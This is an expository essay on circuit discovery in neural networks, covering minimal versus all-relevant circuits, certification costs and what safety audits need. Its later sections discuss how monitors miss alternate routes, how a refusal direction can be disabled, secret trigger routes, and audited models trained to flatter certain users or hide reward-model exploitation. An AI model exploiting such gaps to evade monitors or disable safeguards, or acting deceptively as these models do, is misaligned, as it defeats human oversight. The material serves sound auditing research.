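The certified circuits had, on average, at most about three more components than the sampled circuits, but took thousands of times longer to find. Most of the sampled circuits failed verification, so on these networks, sufficiency on a few inputs is weak evidence of sufficiency on nearby inputs.

A second experiment varied the omitted components instead of the image. The certified circuits had to work for every combination of values that those components could take on nearby images. For MNIST, the circuits averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 under zero ablation. A likely reason is that zero can be further from a neuron's normal value than any value the neuron takes on nearby images.

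The search for smallest circuits was the slowest. On the MNIST network, removing groups of up to three neurons took thousands of verification queries per image, which the researchers spread across 14 parallel processes. In some cases, ordinary greedy removal had already found a smallest circuit, but the researchers could confirm this only because the circuit's size matched the lower bound.

### One witness, or every smaller set

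For large language models, researchers have to rely on samples of prompts. He and colleagues calculate how many interventions are needed to support a claim based on such samples. They apply the copying test from their small recurrent networks to attention heads, copying the outputs of a set of heads at the final token from a run on a donor prompt into a run on a base prompt. The set is sufficient if this switches the model to the donor prompt's answer on more than, say, 90% of prompt pairs.

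This kind of sufficiency differs from that tested by running a circuit alone, because every other component still runs on the base prompt. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set that suffices for IOI is three S-Inhibition Heads, which rely on the Name Movers to write the answer. The sizes below therefore can't be compared with the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit.

The claim "some set of k heads suffices" needs only one example, which He and colleagues call a witness. The number of interventions depends mainly on how far the witness's true success rate μ is above the threshold τ. If the chance of a false certificate is at most α, the average number of interventions is at least

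ln(1/α) / kl(μ, τ), where kl(μ, τ) = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

With α = 5% and τ = 90%, testing a set that works 95% of the time takes at least 180 interventions, while testing one that works 91% of the time takes about 5,200. Close to the threshold, halving the gap between a set's success rate and τ quadruples the number of interventions required.

To show that no smaller set suffices, an experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Most are easy to rule out. If a set worked at least 90% of the time, it would fail on two independent prompts in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to reject it at the 5% level. Testing many sets doesn't require a stricter level for each. If the overall claim is false, some smaller set works, and the experimenter would have to wrongly reject that set to certify the claim, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

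He and colleagues tested this on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads, estimated their success rates in a pilot study, and recorded each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need before certification began. They certified 220 of the 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of them.

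These examples are for recalling a country's capital, with a threshold of 90%.

| Model | Certified claim | Interventions | To rule out all single heads | To rule out all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3 heads suffice | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 heads suffice | 132 | 800 | not needed |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 heads suffice | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 5 heads suffice | 14,093 | 960 | 230,944 |

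The three Qwen circuit sizes are exact, but SmolLM2's smallest set could have three, four or five heads. Establishing the five-head claim took a lot of computation because the set worked only about 90.7% of the time.

Across all the models, ruling out single heads took about 1,000 interventions and ruling out pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Ruling out larger sets soon becomes impractical. The smallest Qwen model has 336 heads, which form 6.3 million groups of three. Even at two interventions per group, ruling them all out would take more than 12 million interventions.

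These figures leave out the work of finding the witness. The searches and pilot studies used about 8 million interventions, more than 20 times as many as the 220 certificates used. Each of these interventions took less compute because it reused stored activations, but the totals still show that checking a good circuit can take much less work than finding it.

### Training runs that end with different circuits

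A certificate applies only to the network that the researchers tested. He and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia-160m that differed only in the random seed used for training. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate on IOI, but their smallest sufficient sets varied:

- one head in two runs
- two heads in four runs
- three heads in three runs
- five heads in the remaining run, where no single head or pair worked but the search might have missed a set of three or four

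In one run, the best single head was enough to switch the answer on 99.4% of prompts. In another, the best managed only 23.6%.

Circuit size also changed during training. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the size of the smallest set they found changed twelve times, ranging from one head to five. Some of these changes may reflect small movements across the 90% threshold, but the best single head's success rate also fell from 93% to 29%, which is a large change in how the model does the task. Researchers could not tell from accuracy alone that an old circuit explanation no longer fits.

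### What would an all-relevant claim take?

Completeness takes so much computation to establish for the same reason. A single context in which removing a head changes the result is enough to show that the head is relevant, but showing that it is irrelevant requires checking every context, as in all-relevant feature selection. With 144 heads, the 143 heads other than the one being tested can each be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁴³, or about 10⁴³, contexts.

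| Claim about 144 heads | What the experimenter has to test |
|---|---|
| This set is sufficient | the set itself |
| This set is blocking | one joint removal |
| This set of k heads is a minimal sufficient set, if extra heads do no harm | the set, and the set without each of its k members |
| No set of one or two heads is sufficient | 10,440 sets |
| This head is relevant | one context, with and without the head |
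| This head is irrelevant | about 10⁴³ contexts, with and without the head |

For an all-relevant explanation to be correct, the last claim must hold for every head it leaves out. Researchers can weaken the claim by limiting how many other heads they remove. To look for heads that matter after at most one other head is removed, they need to test removing each head and each pair of heads, or 10,440 combinations. But the experiment that exposed the IOI backups removed three Name Movers first. Testing every head after up to three others are removed requires removing every group of up to four heads, or about 17.7 million combinations.

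Each combination also needs more prompts if the behaviour survives. Two failures can show that a success rate is below 90%, but showing that it is above 90% takes at least 29 successes in a row. A set that works exactly 90% of the time would produce 28 in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. If the behaviour survives most of the removals, the total is around half a billion runs.

Monotonicity would reduce this number, since a behaviour that survives the removal of four heads would also survive the removal of any three of them. Another option is to restrict the claim to a short list of suspected components. Adolfi et al. prove that the robustness query is manageable when the set H is small, because a computer can try every subset. He et al. ran a search of this size for their own kind of sufficiency, testing all 16,384 subsets of 14 heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 prompt pairs, which took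 33.6 million interventions. An all-relevant claim based on such a search would cover only interactions among the listed heads.

Testing whether a *particular* set is blocking takes much less computation. The experimenter ablates the whole set at once and runs the model once per input. If the behaviour never appears across 29 prompts, that is enough to show that the ablation stops it more than 90% of the time. Using a similar method, He and colleagues certified a claim about refusals. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under monotonicity, this single ablation also shows that no working circuit survives among the remaining components. Finding the *smallest* blocking set again requires a hard search.

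### Bounding what a circuit leaves out

A guarantee about a model can be made without identifying every relevant component. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. Its test case is a one-layer transformer without MLPs that has to output the largest of several numbers.

The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Four positions with 64 possible numbers each give 16.8 million inputs. A good explanation shortens the proof by showing that many inputs can be handled together. A checking program takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

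For the bound to be valid, the program also has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a circuit favours the right answer by 3 points, and each omitted component can change this margin by at most 0.1. Twenty omitted components can lower the margin by at most 2, so the right answer is still guaranteed. With forty, the bound has to allow for a drop of 4, so the proof fails even if their effects nearly always cancel in practice.

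Gross and colleagues called this problem "compounding structureless errors" and identified it as a main obstacle to short proofs. They suggested that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case. In their small model, they found preliminary evidence that better understanding gives shorter proofs, and they could use the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful an explanation was. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on the method and recommends it for judging explanations found by other means, because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

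A proof of this kind needs only a bound on the combined effect of the omitted components, not a description of what each one does. A minimal circuit with such a bound can therefore support a guarantee about the intact model even if nobody has identified the circuit's backups. But the bound no longer applies once someone removes part of the circuit, because the omitted components may then behave differently.

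## Does a good explanation need every relevant part?

A proof can allow for an omitted component by bounding its effect, but a bound doesn't help someone who wants to understand how a model arrives at "Mary". Philosophers of science have long argued about what an explanation must include, usually using cells, brains and fluids as examples. Their positions closely match the standards for circuits.

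### More relevant detail, or less detail?

On the mechanistic view, we explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it and how they work together. Critics objected that every extra detail would then improve an explanation, so the best explanation of a heartbeat would include every molecule. Carl Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that only relevant details count. In their view, an explanation gets better as it includes more of the parts that make a difference to the phenomenon, and it is complete when it includes all of them and nothing else. A complete explanation of the toy network would therefore include exactly the parts in {S, A, B}.

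Craver and Kaplan always treat the phenomenon as a contrast, such as why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John". Resampling builds such a contrast into the experiment, because a component with the same value on both prompts cannot count as relevant. Completeness is also an ideal, not a rule for what to publish. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details.

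In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts with a description of the causes that guarantees the event, then removes or blurs details as long as the description still guarantees it. If a brick breaks a window, the description omits the brick's colour and replaces its exact weight with "heavy enough". This resembles greedy pruning, and in the toy network it ends with {S, A} or {S, B}. But Strevens counts a factor as making a difference if it survives in at least one of these pared-down descriptions, so two copies that are both active both count. A dormant backup does not, because it played no part in causing the answer.

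Robert Batterman and Collin Rice asked in 2014 why fluids made of very different molecules flow in the same way. A crude model of particles hopping around a grid reproduces the flow, and they argue that it also explains it, because physicists can show that the details it omits don't matter. Similarly, all ten training runs of Pythia-160m produced models that learned IOI, but their smallest sufficient sets differed, so a list of heads can't explain why all ten succeeded. Batterman and Rice's standard is demanding because it requires researchers to show that the omitted parts are irrelevant.

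Much of this disagreement is about components like D, not components like B. Compare three claims about the toy network:

- If S, A and D are working, the behaviour occurs.
- If S and A are working, the behaviour occurs.
- If S and at least one of A and B are working, the behaviour occurs.

Each claim is stronger than the one before because it covers all the same cases and more. Leaving out D and including B both make the explanation more general. Someone who prefers sparse explanations because they are more general therefore has a reason to include the backup.

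### Causes that were not needed

Redundancy also makes it hard to say what counts as a cause. In 1965, J. L. Mackie gave the example of a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby. It was not necessary either, since a fallen lamp could have started a fire too. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

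Component A fits this description. It cannot produce the behaviour alone, but it is a necessary part of {S, A}, which can. The set {S, A} is itself unnecessary because {S, B} also works. S differs only in that it belongs to every sufficient set. If adding components never disrupts the behaviour, the all-relevant set consists of the components that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set, so Mackie's idea supports the inclusive standard.

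To say that the short circuit *caused* this particular fire, Mackie also required that every sufficient condition present included it. If B is dormant, A meets this requirement and is the cause. If A and B are identical and both active, neither meets it, even though together they produce the behaviour. Removing one component at a time also fails to identify either as a cause. Similarly, if two stones hit a bottle at the same moment, removing just one makes no difference because the other would still break the bottle.

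Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl later dealt with such cases by letting the analyst set other factors to values they did not actually have, then vary the factor being tested. The first stone counts as a cause because it makes a difference once the second is removed. The test for weak relevance likewise removes B before testing A. Halpern and Pearl had to restrict which hypothetical changes were allowed, since otherwise too many things would count as causes. Circuit researchers face the same choice when they decide which components to remove before testing another.

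### The case for small circuits

The simplest argument for a small circuit is that people can follow it. Wang and colleagues could sort 26 heads into seven groups and describe what each group does, but nobody could do this for thousands of edges. Completeness alone also doesn't make an explanation good, because the whole model is complete and explains nothing. And relevance depends on a threshold, which would include almost every component if it were set low enough.

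A small circuit can also reveal a pattern that a full list of relevant components would not. Chang and Bergen found that predicting a word from the one before it takes about 10 million parameters, most of them in the first MLP, in every model they studied, including models with up to a billion parameters. They also found such subnetworks in untrained models, although these matched the word-pair statistics less well, so some of the pattern may come from the architecture and the search for subnetworks.

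How much a small circuit can explain depends on the question. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) estimates which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's output. A small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the model's most likely next tokens, and the denser computation in the rest of the network refined this rough prediction. Explaining why a word ranked first may therefore require far fewer components than explaining why it got a probability of 62%.

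### When a circuit outperforms the model

The strongest experimental case for leaving parts out comes from image recognition. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that recognise one class of object, such as crocodiles. Their method deletes a random 60% or so of the example images, runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only components selected in more than 95% of runs. With these settings, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or swapping any one image would not change a definite decision to keep or reject a component.

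The table shows the best accuracy each kind of circuit reached and the share of components it used. The image results are for ResNet-101. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because image classifiers mislabel them.

| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83%, using 70% of components | 95%, using 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60%, using 40% | 94%, using 34% |
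| IOI in GPT-2 small | 100% | 100%, using 30% of edges | 100%, using 13% |

As the image circuits grew, their accuracy rose and then fell, because the larger ones included features that favoured other classes. The language circuits' accuracy levelled off without falling.

These results show that extra components can do harm, but not that the smaller circuit explains the model better. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right on 94% of images and the full model on 7%, so the two gave different answers on at least 87% of them. An explanation of why the model misclassifies a photograph needs to include the competing features that the circuit leaves out.

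The accuracy score also does not count false positives, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. Removing the evidence for other classes could make a circuit more likely to do this. Testing the crocodile circuit on pictures of other animals would show how much of the accuracy gain is real.

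### One route described as the only one

For the class "digital watch", certification kept neurons that responded to watch faces and dials. Many of the neurons it dropped responded to hands and wrists, and the smaller circuit was more accurate. Anani and colleagues reasonably call the hand and wrist cues spurious. But if the full model responds to wrists when it classifies pictures, an explanation that leaves this out makes the model look more sensible than it is.

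Requiring stability can also remove useful components, especially those that can replace one another. Suppose a discovery algorithm picks A on half of the random samples and B on the other half. Neither reaches 95%, so the certified circuit contains only S and doesn't work. This did not happen in GPT-2, where the certified circuits kept their full accuracy.

Most discovery methods have the opposite flaw and keep only one copy. Readers will assume the published circuit shows the only route, and a team that publishes {S, B} will appear to contradict one that published {S, A}.

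The philosopher James Woodward judges explanations by how many questions they answer about what would happen if things were different. S, A and B can be kept or removed in eight combinations. Someone who believes that {S, A} is the only route will predict seven of the eight results correctly. They will be wrong only when A alone is removed, which is one of the first experiments anyone would try.

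### One route and a note about the rest

A compromise is to describe one circuit in full and state how many alternatives exist. This keeps the explanation short without implying that there is only one route. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and report its uncertainty. But while more data will narrow an ordinary estimate, testing more prompts won't narrow an explanation to one copy of a component if the model really has two.

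A search cannot rule out further circuits, so to report the count honestly, researchers would usually have to write "at least 14" and give the ablation method and threshold.

Even an exact count of minimal circuits can make a behaviour seem more complicated than it is. Suppose a behaviour has ten steps and two interchangeable heads can perform each one. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal circuits, but they use only 20 heads and one sentence can describe them all. Listing the steps and the substitutes for each is more useful than counting circuits. For the toy network, this gives "S, then A or B", which is as easy to follow as {S, A} and includes every relevant component.

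This works well when substitutes do the same job, as the backup heads in IOI roughly do. It works less well when the alternatives overlap irregularly, or when several components contribute to the same result and any seven of twelve, say, are enough. Researchers can then still report one circuit and how many they found, but they should not suggest that they have described the whole mechanism.

### How attribution graphs leave things out

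Anthropic's attribution graphs are a practical attempt to keep an explanation readable while measuring what it leaves out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a second network built from features that are easier to interpret. They then graphed the active features, input tokens and possible outputs for a single prompt, with error nodes for whatever the features fail to capture. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges.

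The pruning method estimates each node's influence on the output by adding up its influence along every path, then keeps the nodes with the most influence. For example, if node A supplies 60% of the output's input and node S supplies half of A's input, the path from S through A counts for 30%.

Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts that the graph shows. Suppose a node gets 60% of its input from A, 30% from B and 10% from an error node. The graph accounts for 90% of that input. If pruning removes B, its share is added to the error, and the graph accounts for only 60%. The score averages such figures over the graph, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, the results were:

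| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the circuit from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by 0.17, and cutting it further to 27 lowers the score by another 0.12. Few other circuit methods let readers see how much the score falls as the circuit gets simpler.

But the score does not measure completeness as Wang and colleagues define it. It describes the undamaged model on one prompt, so omitting a dormant backup does not lower it. Ameisen and colleagues recognise that inactive features can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer", and a graph of active features does not show the suppressed ones. They suggest searching for features that a single ablation would activate. This search would find B in the toy network,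 but it could miss a backup that responds only after several heads are removed.

The score also doesn't cover how the model determines where to attend, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word, which is the interesting part.

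The paper's simplified diagrams omit still more, including features that the model needs. Diagrams of addition, for example, often leave out features for "this is a math problem". Craver and Kaplan's contrasts can justify this omission, because such a feature helps explain why the model answers with a number at all, but not why it answers 95 rather than 94, since it is active in both cases. Ameisen and colleagues also warn against asking only for necessary components, because several mechanisms often contribute to a result in parallel.

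### Moving away from full explanation

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its main goal was no longer to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now prioritizes work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and work that describes what models are thinking at other levels of abstraction.

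The reasons are largely practical. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and have behaved badly in ways that need investigating now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. Both decisions are evidence about how much work a complete account takes, but they don't show that it would be less valuable if someone had one.

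One of the alternatives is to describe a model's internal state in words, without listing components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write such descriptions and a second to reconstruct the state from them. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Such a description can show a reader what the model is representing without settling which heads belong in a circuit. It does not identify the components that produced the state or those that would take over if they failed.

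In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons can be understood without a second network to untangle them. He reports that 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer of improved image models are easy to interpret. If he is right, a complete explanation would still include just as many components, but each would take less effort to understand, which weakens the case for the smallest possible circuit.

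## Which standard does a safety audit need?

A reader who wants to understand a behaviour can accept a short explanation with a note about what it omits. A safety auditor has to support a specific claim that other people will act on. The table lists five claims an auditor might make and what each requires under the earlier definitions. In the running example, the behaviour needs S and at least one of A and B.

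| Claim | What the auditor has to show | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| This mechanism can produce the behaviour | a sufficient set | {S, A} or {S, B} |
| Disabling it stops the behaviour | a blocking set | {S} or {A, B} |
| A monitor on these components will see every occurrence | a blocking set and a suitable alarm rule | {S} or {A, B} |
| No other route exists | that every sufficient set contains this one | false for {S, A} |
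| This document describes how the system decides | an account that a second auditor would reproduce | {S, A, B}, if both use the same tests |

One sufficient set is enough to show that a mechanism *can* produce a behaviour. But {S, B} supports this claim even if B does nothing in the undamaged model, so the claim doesn't explain how the model arrived at any particular answer.

Disabling a mechanism stops the behaviour only if the mechanism is a blocking set, by definition. A sufficient set may not be one if the model has separate routes to the behaviour.

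Monitoring leads to the same requirement. If an auditor watches a set of components W, the auditor will miss the behaviour when it occurs through a sufficient set that shares no components with W. W must therefore share a component with every sufficient set, which makes it a blocking set if adding components never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

What an alarm catches also depends on which combination of active components sets it off. {S, A} is a blocking set, but an alarm that goes off only when S and A are both active will miss every occurrence through B. An alarm on S alone will catch every occurrence, but it will also go off when S is active for other reasons. With {A, B}, the alarm has to go off when either component is active. An alarm on A alone is enough if A is active whenever the behaviour occurs in normal use, but the auditor would then have to show that B never produces the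 behaviour without A on any input the model will receive.

Failing to find another route doesn't prove that none exists. There is a shortcut if extra components never do harm. Suppose a circuit is sufficient, and removing any one of its members from the full model stops the behaviour. Every member is then strongly relevant and belongs to every sufficient set, so every route uses all of them. For a circuit of 26 heads, this takes 27 tests, one for sufficiency and one for each removal. The circuit {S, A} fails this check because the behaviour continues when the auditor removes A.

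The shortcut can give the wrong answer when some components oppose the behaviour. If the network also contains E, the opposing component that makes both A and B necessary alongside S, then {S, A, B} passes all the tests. But {S, A} and {S, B} are each sufficient when E is ablated. An input that silenced E would let the network produce the behaviour through either of these two routes, which the auditor had ruled out.

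A document about how the system decides must not depend on which auditor wrote it. If one auditor files {S, A} and another files {S, B}, a regulator receives two different accounts of one system. Filing the all-relevant set, {S, A, B}, avoids this as long as the auditors use the same ablation method, inputs and threshold.

### Repairing the running example

Suppose a pruning algorithm returns {S, A}, and the auditor removes only A to disable the behaviour with as small a change as possible. The behaviour stops when the circuit runs alone, so the repair seems to work, but in the full model the behaviour continues through B. Real models can behave this way too. Somani removed two heads from the quotation circuit, and 1,256 of 1,280 answers stayed correct.

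Testing the repair in the full model would reveal the failure, but it wouldn't show what else to remove. The auditor could remove S instead, since every route needs it. But if a harmless behaviour needs both S and D, removing S would break that behaviour too.

| Removed from the full network | Unwanted behaviour | Harmless behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | occurs | works |
| A | continues through B | works |
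| S | stops | lost |
| S and A | stops | lost |
| A and B | stops | works |

Removing the whole reported circuit does as much harm as removing S. The best repair is to remove A and B, but the reported circuit doesn't include B. The auditor can find B by removing A and rerunning the search on the remaining network, which returns {S, B}.

The best components to remove depend on the side effects. If removing S lowers performance on harmless tasks by 5 units, and removing A or B lowers it by 1 unit each, then removing both A and B lowers it by 2 and is better than removing S. With ten interchangeable components instead of two, removing them all would lower it by 10, so removing S would be better. The auditor needs to know the alternative blocking sets to make this comparison, and a single minimal circuit doesn't provide them.

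Later training can also undo a repair. Somani replaced heads with explicit rules in a much smaller transformer of about 8,000 parameters, and retraining produced a route around them. When the training was changed so that each replaced head had to matter, the mechanism moved to another head further downstream. Somani's training rewarded the behaviour directly, so ordinary fine-tuning may pose less of a risk, but the auditor should still retest the blocking set after any further training.

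### A certified result about refusal

The clearest example of a certified disabling claim comes from a study by He and colleagues of how language models refuse harmful requests. In five models, they needed 120 to 200 queries to certify that refusal depends on a single direction, a particular pattern across the numbers in the residual stream. The models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the direction was disabled and at most 1.4% afterward.

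This supports the claim that disabling the mechanism stops the behaviour. The direction corresponds to S, a bottleneck that forms a blocking set by itself. The certificate shows that at least one such direction exists, which is why it took so few queries. It doesn't show that this is the only direction with this effect, or that no other route to refusal exists on other kinds of request. It also doesn't identify the heads and MLPs that write to the direction or read from it.

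He et al. also tested the converse and found that activating a direction of this kind made the models refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests. This supports the claim that the mechanism can produce refusal, but it doesn't show that the direction would be sufficient alone, because the rest of the model was still running.

A small blocking set makes a behaviour easy to disable, which an auditor wants for an unwanted behaviour but not for a safeguard. A minimal sufficient circuit doesn't show whether a safeguard has a small blocking set, because it would look the same for a safeguard with ten interchangeable heads as for one with a single head and no backup. The refusal rate doesn't distinguish these two safeguards either, as He and colleagues point out.

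### Would a second auditor file the same document?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". In August 2026, Mahale tested whether circuit discovery could reliably supply this information by measuring how often two defensible analyses of the same model would lead to the same statement.

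The circuits came from the IOI runs on GPT-2 small described earlier. Combining the options for discovery method, ablation, corrupted inputs, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed gave 15,840 settings. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold, leaving 7,561. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement for the file. In the main version, the statement named the dominant layers (early, middle or late) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

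If n_c of the N settings produce statement c, the share of pairs that disagree is

F = 1 − Σ over statements c of n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

The result was 73.2%, out of a possible maximum of about 89% for nine statements. The most common statement, that the circuit is distributed and mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the settings. The next most common, that the circuit is sparse and mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. These two statements contradict each other, even though they describe the same model doing the same task.

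Mahale then tried to make the disagreement go away.

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All usable settings | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Simplest statement for a person affected by a decision, with two possible versions | 39.5% |
| Statement about layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| The same, with randomly chosen edges | 38.2% |

In the last two rows, the discovered circuits match each other more often than random ones do, so they carry some information. But even in the most favourable comparison, more than a quarter of pairs differ on where in the model the behaviour takes place.

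Circuit size explains much of the headline figure. A third of the usable settings produced circuits of ten edges. Accuracy rose with size, from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits were hardly better than guessing between two names. An auditor who first tested for sufficiency would have rejected them. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same statement, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because so did all random circuits with 1,000 or more edges. The most worrying result is at 2,000 edges, where 57% of pairs disagreed, although random circuits of that size never did.

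These circuits do not seem to be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would agree almost as often by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the pairs scored 0.015.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it. The figures weight every combination of settings equally, including some that few experts would choose, so they don't measure how often real auditors would disagree.

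Switching to the all-relevant standard would remove the arbitrary choice between A and B, but not the differences caused by the settings. Standardising one setting doesn't help much either. Standardising the ablation method alone lowered disagreement by only 3 percentage points, and standardising the seed alone lowered it by less than 0.1.

Mahale proposes that anyone filing a circuit-based statement should declare the range of defensible settings, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report what share of the settings support the statement. A regulator could then require support from, say, at least 80% of settings without deciding which settings are correct. In the running example, if half the settings return {S, A} and half return {S, B}, neither circuit's statement passes. "S, then A or B" passes if every setting supports it.

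### A checklist for circuit claims

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for shared auditing guidelines. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods prevented a direct comparison.

As an example of what guidelines might look like, they offer a checklist for claims about minimal circuits. A language model reads the written explanation and marks whether it gives evidence on each point:

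- a claim that the circuit is minimal or sparse
- sufficiency
- necessity
- small size
- performance on held-out or shifted data
- examples that are not cherry-picked
- causal experiments, such as ablation
- comparison with null baselines, such as random models
- repetition with different seeds
- alternative ways of breaking ties during greedy pruning

A sample explanation of an IOI circuit passed the first eight items and failed the last two. The item about ties is especially useful for a network with redundant routes, because an auditor who tries both orders of removal will find both {S, A} and {S, B}.

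The item on necessity needs to be more precise, because in the repair example A was necessary in the isolated circuit but not in the full model. Only a test in the full model shows whether a repair would work.

Lan and colleagues do address redundancy elsewhere. Their ten steps for auditing activation patching, the family of experiments that includes noising and denoising, end with a check for negative or redundant components. They also list ignoring backup circuits as a common mistake and recommend testing explanations under several ablations. Adding these checks to the list for minimal circuits would make that list much more useful for the disabling and monitoring claims.

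They stress that passing a checklist doesn't prove an explanation right, and one of their examples shows why. In it, auditors reproduce the main results of an imagined study of a model that flags possible heart attacks, and they find the experiments well designed. But the study measured success only by the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors instead use the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect. A program that only checks whether a paper reports causal experiments would have passed this study.

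### Behaviour that the test inputs never trigger

Even a perfect search for relevant components covers only the inputs that the auditor tests. Suppose the toy network has another component, T, which produces the behaviour by itself when the prompt contains a rare phrase. If no test prompt contains the phrase, T stays inactive, and removing it has no effect, as with D, no matter which other components the auditor removes. Testing every subset of components would still return {S, A, B} as the all-relevant set.

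The minimal and all-relevant standards therefore share this gap. T is irrelevant on the test inputs, and the error is to assume the same for other inputs. When someone uses the phrase, removing S no longer stops the behaviour, a monitor on A and B detects nothing, and the behaviour has a route that the auditor had ruled out. Removing A is enough to expose B, but no ablation on the old prompts will expose T, so the auditor needs new inputs to find it.

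Random sampling limits the risk but doesn't remove it. If a route operates on 0.3% of inputs, there is about a 5% chance that 1,000 random prompts will all miss it, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A system that handles a million requests a day would use that route about 3,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. Random sampling doesn't protect against someone who plants a trigger and keeps it secret.

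Circuits can fail even on new inputs of the kind they were selected on. For the task of closing a bracket with the right type, Somani selected a circuit that was correct on all 256 development prompts but on only 247 of 256 fresh ones. A circuit selected on 512 prompts got 255 of 256 fresh prompts right. The next, selected on 768 prompts, was correct on all 512 fresh ones, but it included all 144 attention heads. These are failures of sufficiency rather than hidden routes, but both occur because the development prompts didn't exercise everything the task needed.

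The trigger for a behaviour can be very specific. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access rarely discovered this, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. The most effective tool had the model write messages as if it were the user. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to test how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

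### Did circuits help to find planted behaviours?

Audits with planted behaviours are the best available test of auditing methods, because the organisers know the right answer. In 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a planted behaviour. It had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the teams found the hidden objective.

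Anthropic then gave the same problem to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to success. The agents could do worse on an unfamiliar problem, because the developers had used this one while building them.

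These results support using interpretability in audits, but not circuit analysis in particular. The interpretability work in the original audit used sparse autoencoders, networks that extract features from a model's activations. These features help an auditor see which concepts are active, but not which components produce the behaviour. Anthropic researchers later traced some of the circuits behind the hidden objective, but they already knew what the objective was.

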